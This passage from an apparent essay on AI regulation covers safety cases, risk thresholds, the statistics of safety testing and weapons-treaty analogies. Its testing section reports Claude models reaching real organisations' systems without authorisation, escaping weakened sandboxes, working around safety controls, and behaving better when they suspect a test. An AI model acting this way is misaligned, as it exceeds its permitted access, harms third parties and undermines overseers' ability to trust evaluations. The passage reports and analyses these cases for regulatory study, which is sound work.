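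Loss of control is harder to estimate than misuse, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and three co-authors, proposed that companies calculate the probability anyway. It called this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, the physicist who said he accepted the first nuclear test after learning that the odds of igniting the atmosphere were slightly under one in three million. The researchers had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four games and measured how often the supervisors won. With a fixed and fairly large gap in ability, the supervisors won 52% of the time in the most favourable game and about 9% in the least favourable. Oversight therefore failed far more often than one time in three million, but these were games with current models, so the results are weak evidence about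 the actual probability of losing control of a superintelligence.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case could give a regulator something to assess even without a credible overall probability. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator must follow general rules and also explain why its own platform is safe.

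*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. For a model that helps programmers, they might look like this:

- The scope is this version of the model, running on the company's servers, with these safeguards.
- The objective is that the model adds less than an agreed amount to the risk of a major cyberattack.
- The argument is that the model can't take over a defended network by itself, and that monitors would catch a customer who used it to help with an attack.
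- The evidence is test results, records of attempts to evade the monitors, and an outside review.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make: that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it had the chance to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument gets harder to make as models improve. By late 2026, OpenAI could hardly have argued that its leading models were incapable of causing a catastrophe through hacking, so a safety case for them would have had to depend on the controls or on the models' behaviour.

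Besides accepting or rejecting such a case, a regulator can ask an expert to challenge its weakest step, approve the model only for the customers and tools the case covers, and write down in advance which events would invalidate it. For example, if a developer relied on the claim that its agents could not leave a test environment, an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would disprove that claim. The regulator could then suspend its approval the same day without first showing that anyone had been harmed.

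The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and wants it to succeed. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In the official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a regulator should also receive a "risk case", in which a second team argues that the system is dangerous. This would help most if that team had the same access to the model as the developer and did not depend on the developer for money.

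### A rule for deciding

A simple calculation shows how small the acceptable risk might be. Suppose a safe system would bring a benefit *B*, an unsafe one would cause a loss *L*, and the chance that the system is unsafe is *p*. Banning it brings neither. The expected value of permitting it is

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*,

which is positive only if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the possible loss is 1,000 times the benefit, the highest permissible probability of that loss is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A system that was 99% likely to be safe would have a 1% chance of causing the loss, about ten times the limit.

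| Loss compared with benefit | Permit only if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% |

The rule also helps decide who should bear the burden of proof. If the possible loss is about as large as the benefit, a system may well be worth permitting even when the evidence on its safety is unclear, so the government can reasonably have to prove danger. If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, any risk above 0.1% is too high. Unclear evidence almost always means a risk above that, so the developer should have to prove safety.

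A company deciding for itself would accept too much risk, even if it used the same formula. Suppose a model would earn its developer $50 billion and produce $500 billion in total benefits, including the developer's earnings. If the model started a pandemic, the loss would be $100 trillion, the figure Ball used, but a company worth $1 trillion could lose no more than $1 trillion. The company would expect to gain from releasing the model if the chance of a pandemic was below 4.8%, while society would expect to gain only if it was below 0.5%.

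### When waiting lowers the danger

The basic rule compares permitting a system now with never permitting it. A regulator can also wait. Suppose that a year of research would reduce the danger from *p* to *q*, and that the delay would cost *D* of the benefit if the system turned out to be safe. Waiting a year and then permitting the system is better than permitting it now if

(*p* − *q*)(*B* + *L*) > (1 − *q*)*D*.

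When the danger is small, this means that waiting must reduce it by more than about *D*/(*B* + *L*).

If the possible loss is 1,000 times the benefit and a year's delay forfeits 5% of the benefit, waiting a year is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of danger by more than 0.005 percentage points. So even a system with a 0.05% chance of being dangerous, which is below the 0.1% limit, should wait if another year would bring the chance down to 0.04%. The regulator should stop waiting once another year would lower the chance by less than 0.005 points, provided the chance is already below 0.1%.

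For the same reason, a permanent ban can be worse than a conditional one. If a system has a 5% chance of being dangerous, permitting it now has an expected value of about −49 times the benefit. If a year of research reduced that chance to 0.05%, permitting the system then would be worth about 0.45 times the benefit, while a permanent ban would be worth nothing.

Waiting can also increase the danger. Better algorithms make secret projects cheaper, and a careless foreign developer might overtake a careful one. If others would probably build the same system anyway, so that a ban would prevent only a tenth of the expected loss, the limit in the example rises from 0.1% to about 1%. This is a strong argument for an international agreement. Without an agreement, it supports permitting the system only if the danger is below the higher limit, so people who think the danger is 10% would still want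 a ban.

### Why people with the same evidence disagree

Suppose two people both believe that a system has a 1% chance of being dangerous. The first thinks the worst outcome is a severe but recoverable disaster, with a loss ten times the benefit, and would permit any system with less than a 9.1% chance of being dangerous. The second thinks the worst outcome is human extinction, with a loss 10,000 times the benefit, and would permit a system only if the chance were below 0.01%. The first would therefore permit this system and the second would ban it, although neither has reasoned badly. New tests would settle their dispute only if the results moved their shared estimate above 9.1% or below 0.01%.

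This explains much of the disagreement between Scher and colleagues, who take the possible loss to be extinction, and Ball, who gives more weight to the benefits. They also disagree about the probability, but that disagreement is about evidence, so better research could narrow it, and a regulator's scientists could help estimate the probability. How to value a lost century of progress, or people not yet born, is a political question. If Congress doesn't answer it in the law, the official who approves the first model will.

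### Does delay cost lives?

About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent one death in 20, three million more people would die for each year of delay. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can name the people an unreleased system would have saved. The same problem arises when regulators decide whether to approve a medicine.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by considering only people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In one simple calculation, the average person has about 40 years left, but could live about 1,400 years if superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's. Building it would then increase a person's expected lifespan as long as the chance of it killing everyone was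 below 97%.

That calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Comparing immediate building with a delay favours speed much less. The 60 million people who die each year are about 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only one death in 20, a reduction of 0.04 points would be enough. Bostrom's own models often favour moving quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

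Counting future generations greatly strengthens the case for waiting. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that if all possible future lives count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Few people would accept that conclusion literally, but giving future people even a little weight makes the loss from extinction much larger than the benefit of getting advanced AI a few years earlier. Another problem with the comparison to surgery is that a patient consents to an operation, whereas a company that releases a dangerous system imposes the risk on people who may have refused it.

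Supporters of a ban also reply that most medical benefits could come from specialised AI, which they want to leave legal. The strength of this reply depends on the law. MONITOR or SAFE could allow a protein-folding program, but the Sanders–Casar list of traits would remove general models that many researchers already use, and patients could lose treatments as a result. The case for any delay also depends on using the time to make AI safer. If safety researchers need access to the models that the regulator has halted, a year's delay might not achieve even the 0.04 points.

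## Can tests show that a system is safe?

An approval law works only if someone can tell, before release, whether a model is safe. The regulator would need evidence about whether the model could cause serious harm (its capability) and whether it would (its disposition).

Evidence about capability may be enough to show that a weak model is safe. A system that cannot break into a computer network is no threat to networks, however badly it behaves. The leading models of late 2026 can break into networks, as the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test confirmed. A regulator would therefore have to judge how these models tend to behave and whether the safeguards around them are adequate, which is much harder.

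### Why a failed attempt is weak evidence of inability

A test can show that a model is able to write working attack code, but if the model fails, testers learn only that it could not do the task with the instructions, tools and time they gave it.

Testers may also miss a dangerous ability by chance. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts and testers let it try ten times, they have a 90% chance of seeing no successes. Someone who later runs it 500 times has a 99% chance of seeing at least one. Better instructions or software could also raise the success rate without any change to the model.

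Mozilla spent 2026 looking for flaws in its Firefox browser with one Claude model after another, and each round left fewer and subtler flaws. Claude Mythos 5.2 still found them at roughly twice the rate of the version before it, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). People who test AI models for dangerous abilities should likewise expect better methods to reveal abilities that earlier tests missed.

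Testers can learn more from a model's failure at a dangerous task if they remove its safeguards and give it good tools and many attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in September, describes tests of a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. This version scored high enough at running online influence campaigns to suggest a dangerous ability. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the model was persuading simulated people instead of real ones. So a success can also be ambiguous if the test differs too much from real conditions.

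### Giving a model the chance to misbehave

Testers study a model's disposition by putting it in situations where it could do something wrong and watching what it does. For example, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes how the AI Security Institute (AISI) simulates a model's work inside an AI company to find out whether the model would sabotage safety research.

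Realistic tests can themselves cause harm. In a test it reported in August 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing only after tightening internet access and monitoring the runs in real time, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

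Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents that are harder to interpret. In each, testers told a Claude model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is a practice target may be mistaken rather than badly disposed. But a regulator could not ignore the result, because a model that acts recklessly when it believes nothing is real will do harm if that belief is wrong.

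The more common worry is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is probably being tested and behaves better as a result. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 very often considered that it might be in a test. Its good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, for the reason Cohen and his co-authors gave about long-term planners.

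### How many clean trials are enough?

Even if a model behaved the same in tests as elsewhere, testers would need a great many trials to show that it rarely fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians usually set that chance to 5%:

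(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* log(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in 10 million tasks |
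|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

Showing that a model fails less than once in a million tasks therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If each trial were an hour-long task that cost $20, the test would cost $60 million. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and the testers would need another 1.7 million trials without a second failure to reach the same conclusion.

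Even one catastrophic failure is too many. If people will use a model *N* times, keeping the chance of any catastrophic failure below 5% requires a failure rate below about 0.05/*N* per use. Showing that takes 3 ÷ (0.05/*N*) = 60*N* trials, so testers would have to run the model 60 times as often as its customers ever will.

Testers can get around this by testing only dangerous situations. Suppose one real task in 10,000 gives a model an opportunity to do serious harm. If the model does harm in less than 1% of those tasks, its overall failure rate is below one in a million, and 300 trials without a failure are enough to show this. But the testers have to know which situations are dangerous and how common they are, and the model has to behave the same way in tests as it would outside them.

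### Why real use is different

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they are representative of real use. In practice, neither is likely.

Trials are not independent if they are variations on the same few situations. A thousand versions of a request to summarise a contract teach testers little more than the first 20 did. Every copy of a model also has the same weights, so a flaw that one customer discovers affects all the others. If a model is used ten million times a day, a one-in-a-million failure rate might mean ten unrelated failures a day, or it might mean none for a year and then thousands in an afternoon, after a popular website changes in a way that confuses the model. The average is the same, but the sudden cluster of failures is much more dangerous, particularly if the copies are working together.

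Tests also can't cover uses that nobody has thought of yet. Customers connect a model to new software, leave it running for days and give it jobs that its developer never considered. Some people look for requests that make it fail, so they find rare failures much faster than they would by chance.

How often a model fails depends heavily on the situation. After discovering the last of the four incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other work and found no other case as severe, which puts the rate below one in 100 million. In AISI's test, the rate was nine in 43, or about one in five. The two rates involve different models and somewhat different kinds of failure, but much of the gap is probably because few of the 481 million transcripts would have given a model the opportunity to fail this way, with a hacking task and a live internet connection.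 A regulator could not learn from either rate how often the models fail for paying customers.

### How Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as "low". Its assessment is a good example of what a regulator would receive, because it is recent and covers one of the most capable models available.

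In Anthropic's capability tests, the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for the company's Opus 5.5 model, Pogorelec reported.

The biological tests were less conclusive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants in that scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than three out of ten for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

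Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biology, which a model crosses if it can in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed it. The exercise was also small. Even if 16 people worked separately and all failed, the true success rate could be as high as 17%. Some teams had trouble with the software around the model, so better software might have improved their results.

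To test Mythos 5.2's disposition, Anthropic put it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop software from affecting anything outside it. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, about the same as Opus 5.5 and far less than Mythos 5, which did so in 39%. This is strong evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Mythos 5 in this kind of situation, but it doesn't show that failures are rare enough for the model to be safe. If one real task in 10,000 offered a similar opportunity and the model failed at the same rate, a product that handled ten million tasks a day would have about 31 such failures daily.

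The model may also have behaved differently because it suspected it was being tested. Reviewers scored transcripts from one to ten for evaluation awareness, using tools that read a model's internal activity. A score of six or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least six in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

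cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The size of the effect matters a great deal. If a model misbehaved in 3% of transcripts overall but never when it suspected a test, its rate in the other 57% would be 5.3%, which is worse but not drastically so. If it suspected a test in exactly those cases where it would otherwise have done something terrible, the results would say almost nothing about the danger.

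### How the results became a rating of "low"

No formula turns these numbers into a rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues for its ratings through a series of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known faults in their aims is low, and that a severe, unknown fault affecting everything a model does is very unlikely.

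The company has four reasons for the last of these claims: its experience with earlier models, its experiments in training models badly on purpose, its review of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. It considers some of these reasons fairly weak by themselves and relies on the combination. That is reasonable if the reasons are independent, but they could fail together. A model that hid its aims well could pass the behaviour tests and make the company's experience with earlier models look more reassuring than it should.

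The report lists evaluation awareness among its limitations, as well as the possibility that abilities or behaviour could change suddenly as models grow. A developer's admission of these limitations is useful, but a regulator would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

Mowshowitz says such ratings are "ultimately a function of vibes", though he thinks they usually lead to good decisions. He tentatively agrees that the risk of misaligned behaviour is still low. But he disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. He bases this on METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He and the company were judging from much the same evidence.

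The ratings have also changed quickly. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the risk rating in the summary of its Mythos 5 report from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the report. In August it raised its general estimate from "very low" to "low" because of the hacking incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company was right to respond to new evidence, but the change means that it had been too confident in June, even after extensive testing. A regulator applying a numerical limit such as 0.1% would need to know what probability "low" stands for, and whether anyone could defend that number.

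The company probably ran most of the tests itself. Anthropic wrote in September that it had done so for Mythos 5.1, with some help from outside testers such as METR. Independent evaluators could repeat the sandbox tests and design others the company had never seen. This would reduce the risk that a developer favours its own model, but the outsiders' tests would have the same statistical limits.

### When an approved model becomes a different one

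Tests apply to a particular version of a system. Developers and customers keep changing models after release, and some changes could make the test results irrelevant.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A bank might train an approved model on its own records to improve fraud detection, and accidentally make it more likely to deceive. The three million clean trials on the original would then be much weaker evidence about the bank's version, and nobody would repeat them for each customer.

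New tools, or a loop like Auto-GPT, can add abilities without changing the weights, so approval would have to cover the whole system.

Safeguards can also change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Approval for one should not cover the other. In early testing, Fable 5.2 also blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean the drop came from fewer false alarms. To confirm this, a regulator would have to test both versions with the same set of harmful and harmless requests. Counting blocks would not be enough, because a filter that misses more dangerous requests also blocks fewer.

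A law could require a new review when a developer changes the weights substantially, loosens a safeguard or gives the model a new kind of access. Small changes would need only a notice, since otherwise every minor repair would wait months for approval. Deciding which changes are small is difficult, because a brief round of fine-tuning can affect behaviour unrelated to its purpose.

Open weights make this nearly impossible to enforce, because the regulator may not know who has a copy or how they have changed it. Before approving an open model, a regulator would have to consider what the most dangerous modified version could do, and mostly disregard good behaviour that a user could train away. Some models would then be safe enough to sell as a service but not to release openly.

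### Learning from real use

Developers can deal with part of this by releasing a model in stages. If 1,000 selected customers each give it 100 tasks a day, it will handle three million real tasks in 30 days. If there are no failures, that would support a failure rate below one in a million for similar customers and tasks. The developer could then admit more customers and allow more varied uses.

The argument depends on noticing the failures. If monitors detect only half of them, the upper bound doubles to two in a million. Trusted customers also behave differently from criminals, so a month without trouble is weak evidence about misuse. A staged release does not help with a failure that is catastrophic the first time, or with a model that its developer uses only internally. Anthropic's August report covered a stronger model, "Model 2", that the company did not plan to release. AISI warned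 in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging earlier, while companies are still developing their models.

Continued monitoring can find problems that the tests missed. Companies commonly have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked, apparently to finish users' tasks rather than for any purpose of its own. If the model produced ten million completions a day, that rate would allow up to 1,000 cases daily. Anthropic also took some of its test results as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor than earlier ones. In *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to the subject, AISI says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

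Incident reports let regulators and other developers learn from failures, and AISI's changes to its own tests are evidence that this can work. But someone has to find the incident first. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four cases, which happened in January and was found only in August. A law that gives a company 15 days to report an incident does little good if the company takes seven months to discover it. Regulators could require companies to search regularly, and could themselves check a sample of the records.

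### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, and could in principle avoid the statistical problem. If researchers could see why a model refuses to deceive people, they might be able to predict its behaviour in untested situations without a formal proof or millions of trials.

Tests are not close to showing that leading models are safe. On 3 December 2026, in an update on its priorities, Anthropic's interpretability team said that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team has had more success in translating internal activity into text, and the company now uses monitors based on such tools on its working systems. It does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

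A regulator could still use these tools to question other evidence. If the tools suggested that a model had treated a scenario as a test, evaluators could give that result less weight. But they could not discard every such result and trust the rest, because the scenarios that the model treated as real may be the ones that gave it little opportunity to do harm. The tools could also miss some of the scenarios that a model treated as tests. This evidence may be good enough to justify a limited release of a model that people could withdraw after a mistake. For a model that might take control from its operators, neither the tests nor the tools can yet show that the risk is below 0.1%, the limit that applies when the possible loss is 1,000 times the benefit.

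## What do weapons treaties show about banning only part of a technology?

Weapons treaties ban particular purposes or acts and leave most of the science legal, without requiring anyone to prove that a technology is safe. Governments negotiated them this way because they knew that nerve agents, anthrax and plutonium could kill huge numbers of people, but also wanted pesticides, vaccines and nuclear power. People who want a partial ban on AI often cite these treaties as precedents. How well each treaty works depends largely on what inspectors can check, and with AI there is not always something similar to check.

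### Banning a purpose instead of a list of poisons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Its negotiators adopted a general purpose criterion, which bans toxic chemicals for every purpose except those the treaty permits. A list of banned poisons would have gone out of date whenever chemists invented a new one.

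The definition published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

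Chlorine, for example, is not on any of the convention's lists, and water companies use it to kill germs. It still counted as a chemical weapon when Syrian forces dropped it on people. The Novichok nerve agents that poisoned people in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 were not on the lists either. Governments added them the following year, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

Intention would be a weak test by itself, since any government can say its intentions are peaceful. The words "types and quantities" let inspectors check that claim against the chemicals a country holds. If a country stores 500 tonnes of a chemical but its factories use only five tonnes a year, inspectors have reason to doubt the claim.

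The convention does have three lists, called schedules, but they determine which plants inspectors monitor, not which chemicals are legal.

| Schedule | Chemicals | Example | Plants must declare | Inspectors routinely visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no peaceful use | Sarin | Almost any production | All declared plants |
| 2 | Some peaceful use, but not on a large scale | Thiodiglycol | Over 1 tonne a year | Plants handling over 10 tonnes a year |
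| 3 | Large-scale industrial use | Phosgene | Over 30 tonnes a year | Plants making over 200 tonnes a year |

*Some Schedule 2 chemicals have lower limits. A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total.*

### One chemical under the rules

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes. It is also an ingredient of mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs.

Suppose a factory makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for an ink company. The owner must report this to the national government, which declares the plant to the OPCW and states what the chemical is for. Because the factory makes more than ten tonnes, international inspectors also visit. They look for mustard gas and for equipment that an ink supplier would not need, and they compare production with sales. If the factory sold only 25 tonnes and has three in its tanks, the owner has to explain what happened to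 the other 12. The factory may not export any thiodiglycol to a country outside the convention.

A factory that made only 800 kg would be below every limit in the table and would not have to declare anything. But if its owner meant to turn the chemical into mustard gas, those 800 kg would be a chemical weapon.

Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country at very short notice. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a government that publicly accused another and found nothing would look foolish.

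### What would a general purpose criterion for AI look like?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the Chemical Weapons Convention and the OPCW as a model for controlling AI's computing power, because chemical plants and data centres can both be used for harmless or catastrophic purposes. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that AI should not be exempt just because it is software, since the law of armed conflict regulates weapons by their effects, not their physical form.

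A law on AI could copy the separate roles of the criterion and the schedules. A general rule would define what is illegal, and officials would use a list of abilities or a compute limit only to decide where to look.

The law could also require a system's abilities to be consistent with its stated purpose. If a company said it was building a customer-service assistant but rewarded it for breaking into networks, inspectors would have good reason to doubt the company. This rule would work fairly well for specialised systems but badly for general-purpose models, because almost any ability is consistent with a product that customers use for all kinds of tasks.

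Chemicals are also easier to account for than AI models, because using them consumes them. A tonne of thiodiglycol that has gone into ink can't also become mustard gas, whereas a model can help one customer with a letter while it helps another with a cyberattack.

More fundamentally, the general purpose criterion depends on what people intend. That is enough for mustard gas, which cannot act on its own. But the criterion, like the EU's bans on uses, would not cover a well-meaning company that lost control of its AI system.

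### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, similarly bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But it has no inspectors. Members rely on voluntary reports and on consulting one another when they suspect a violation, as Wasil and colleagues explain.

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme,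 and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that the convention's lack of verification undermined it. They are right, but inspectors might not have solved the problem, because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Quantities also mean much less in biology than in chemistry, because a government can destroy its stocks, keep a small vial in a freezer and grow more within days. When British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, they saw equipment that was hard to justify for peaceful research, but their hosts denied any weapons work.

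In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly because it feared they would expose companies' trade secrets. AI companies would similarly worry about letting inspectors see their code and weights.

A trained AI model is more like a germ than a nerve agent in that a thief who copies its weights onto a few drives can make unlimited copies. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, so it is much easier to notice than growing bacteria. Inspectors would therefore have their best chance of catching a banned model before it was finished.

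### What does 8 kg of plutonium mean?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognises their right to nuclear energy. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

A country can use the same plutonium in reactor fuel or in a bomb, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that it stays in peaceful use. These checks are called safeguards. Countries declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors then measure it, attach seals, install cameras and check the accounts:

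missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 590 kg. The accounts are 10 kg short. That is enough for a bomb, but there may have been no theft. If the plant can measure the plutonium passing through it only to within 1%, the figures could easily be wrong by 80 kg. This is why inspectors also need the cameras and seals.

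The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity". It defines the term as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (quoted in Moore (2025), *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The figure allows for material a bomb-maker would lose during manufacturing. For highly enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

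The IAEA uses a figure of 8 kg of plutonium to decide how often to inspect a plant, so that nobody can remove that much between visits without inspectors noticing. Nuclear treaties do not ban that amount, though people who want a precise legal limit for AI sometimes say they do. The IAEA defined the figure in a glossary, and stated in the 2001 edition that the glossary had "no legal status".

A country may lawfully own far more than 8 kg. Japan has more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its territory, or over 1,000 significant quantities, under IAEA safeguards. But it would violate the treaty if it built a bomb with 4 kg. The US Energy Department uses a figure of 4 kg instead of 8 kg because it makes different assumptions about who might build the bomb. According to Moore, the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same. Because the agency is short of money,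 members' arguments about the change would have little to do with physics.

The closest AI equivalent of a significant quantity is therefore a reporting threshold like the EU's, which developers can legally exceed, rather than the ban on large training runs that Scher and colleagues propose.

Nuclear safeguards work because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to produce and emit detectable radiation. But *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that inspectors who concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and governments then gave the IAEA stronger powers to look for undeclared facilities.

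### A limit of 150 kilotons

Nuclear test treaties more closely resemble the numerical limits people ask for on AI. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests came from political decisions, not from scientists' calculation of a danger. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator, recalled in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that his delegation left the number to the two countries' leaders. Edward Ifft, the deputy head of the American team, describes a similar process in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The State Department wanted a lower number and the Defense Department a higher one. The limit still constrained both countries, because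 between 1972 and 1976 the Soviet Union had conducted at least 24 tests above it and the United States at least 13. So an AI limit could be useful even if politicians choose it somewhat arbitrarily.

The two countries had more trouble measuring yields than choosing the limit. Seismologists estimated a test's yield *Y*, in kilotons, from the magnitude *m* of the shock it caused, using a formula of roughly this form:

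*m* = *a* + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub> *Y*.

The value of *a* depends on the rock. It is about 4.45 at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and about 4.05 in Nevada. For a Kazakhstan test with a magnitude of 6.05, the correct value gives a yield of about 140 kilotons, which was legal. An analyst who used the Nevada value would get about 460 kilotons and accuse the Soviet Union of cheating.

American officials made such accusations for years, until they accepted the lower yields calculated by British seismologists, who had corrected more accurately for the rock. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two sides agreed to let each other measure large tests on site. Each side could drill a hole near the other's bomb, lower a cable into it, and calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable.

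Regulators comparing AI models would face a similar problem, since models trained with the same number of operations can have very different abilities depending on the training method. They would also have no equivalent of the cable, because no instrument measures how dangerous a model is.

Two of the negotiators' other solutions may be more useful for AI. First, they agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would lead to consultations and not count as violations. An AI law could similarly excuse a developer that accidentally exceeded a compute limit by a small amount, if the excess added little danger.

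They also had to deal with "peaceful nuclear explosions", which the Soviet Union used to put out oil-well fires and dig canals. Nobody could reliably tell these from weapons tests by the explosion alone. Ifft explains that each country therefore declared its weapons test sites. Any explosion inside them counted as a weapons test, and any other counted as peaceful and came under a separate treaty with the same limit per explosion. Lawmakers could likewise allow large training runs only in registered data centres, so officials could act against a run anywhere else without proving what its developer intended.

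### Why negotiators moved to zero

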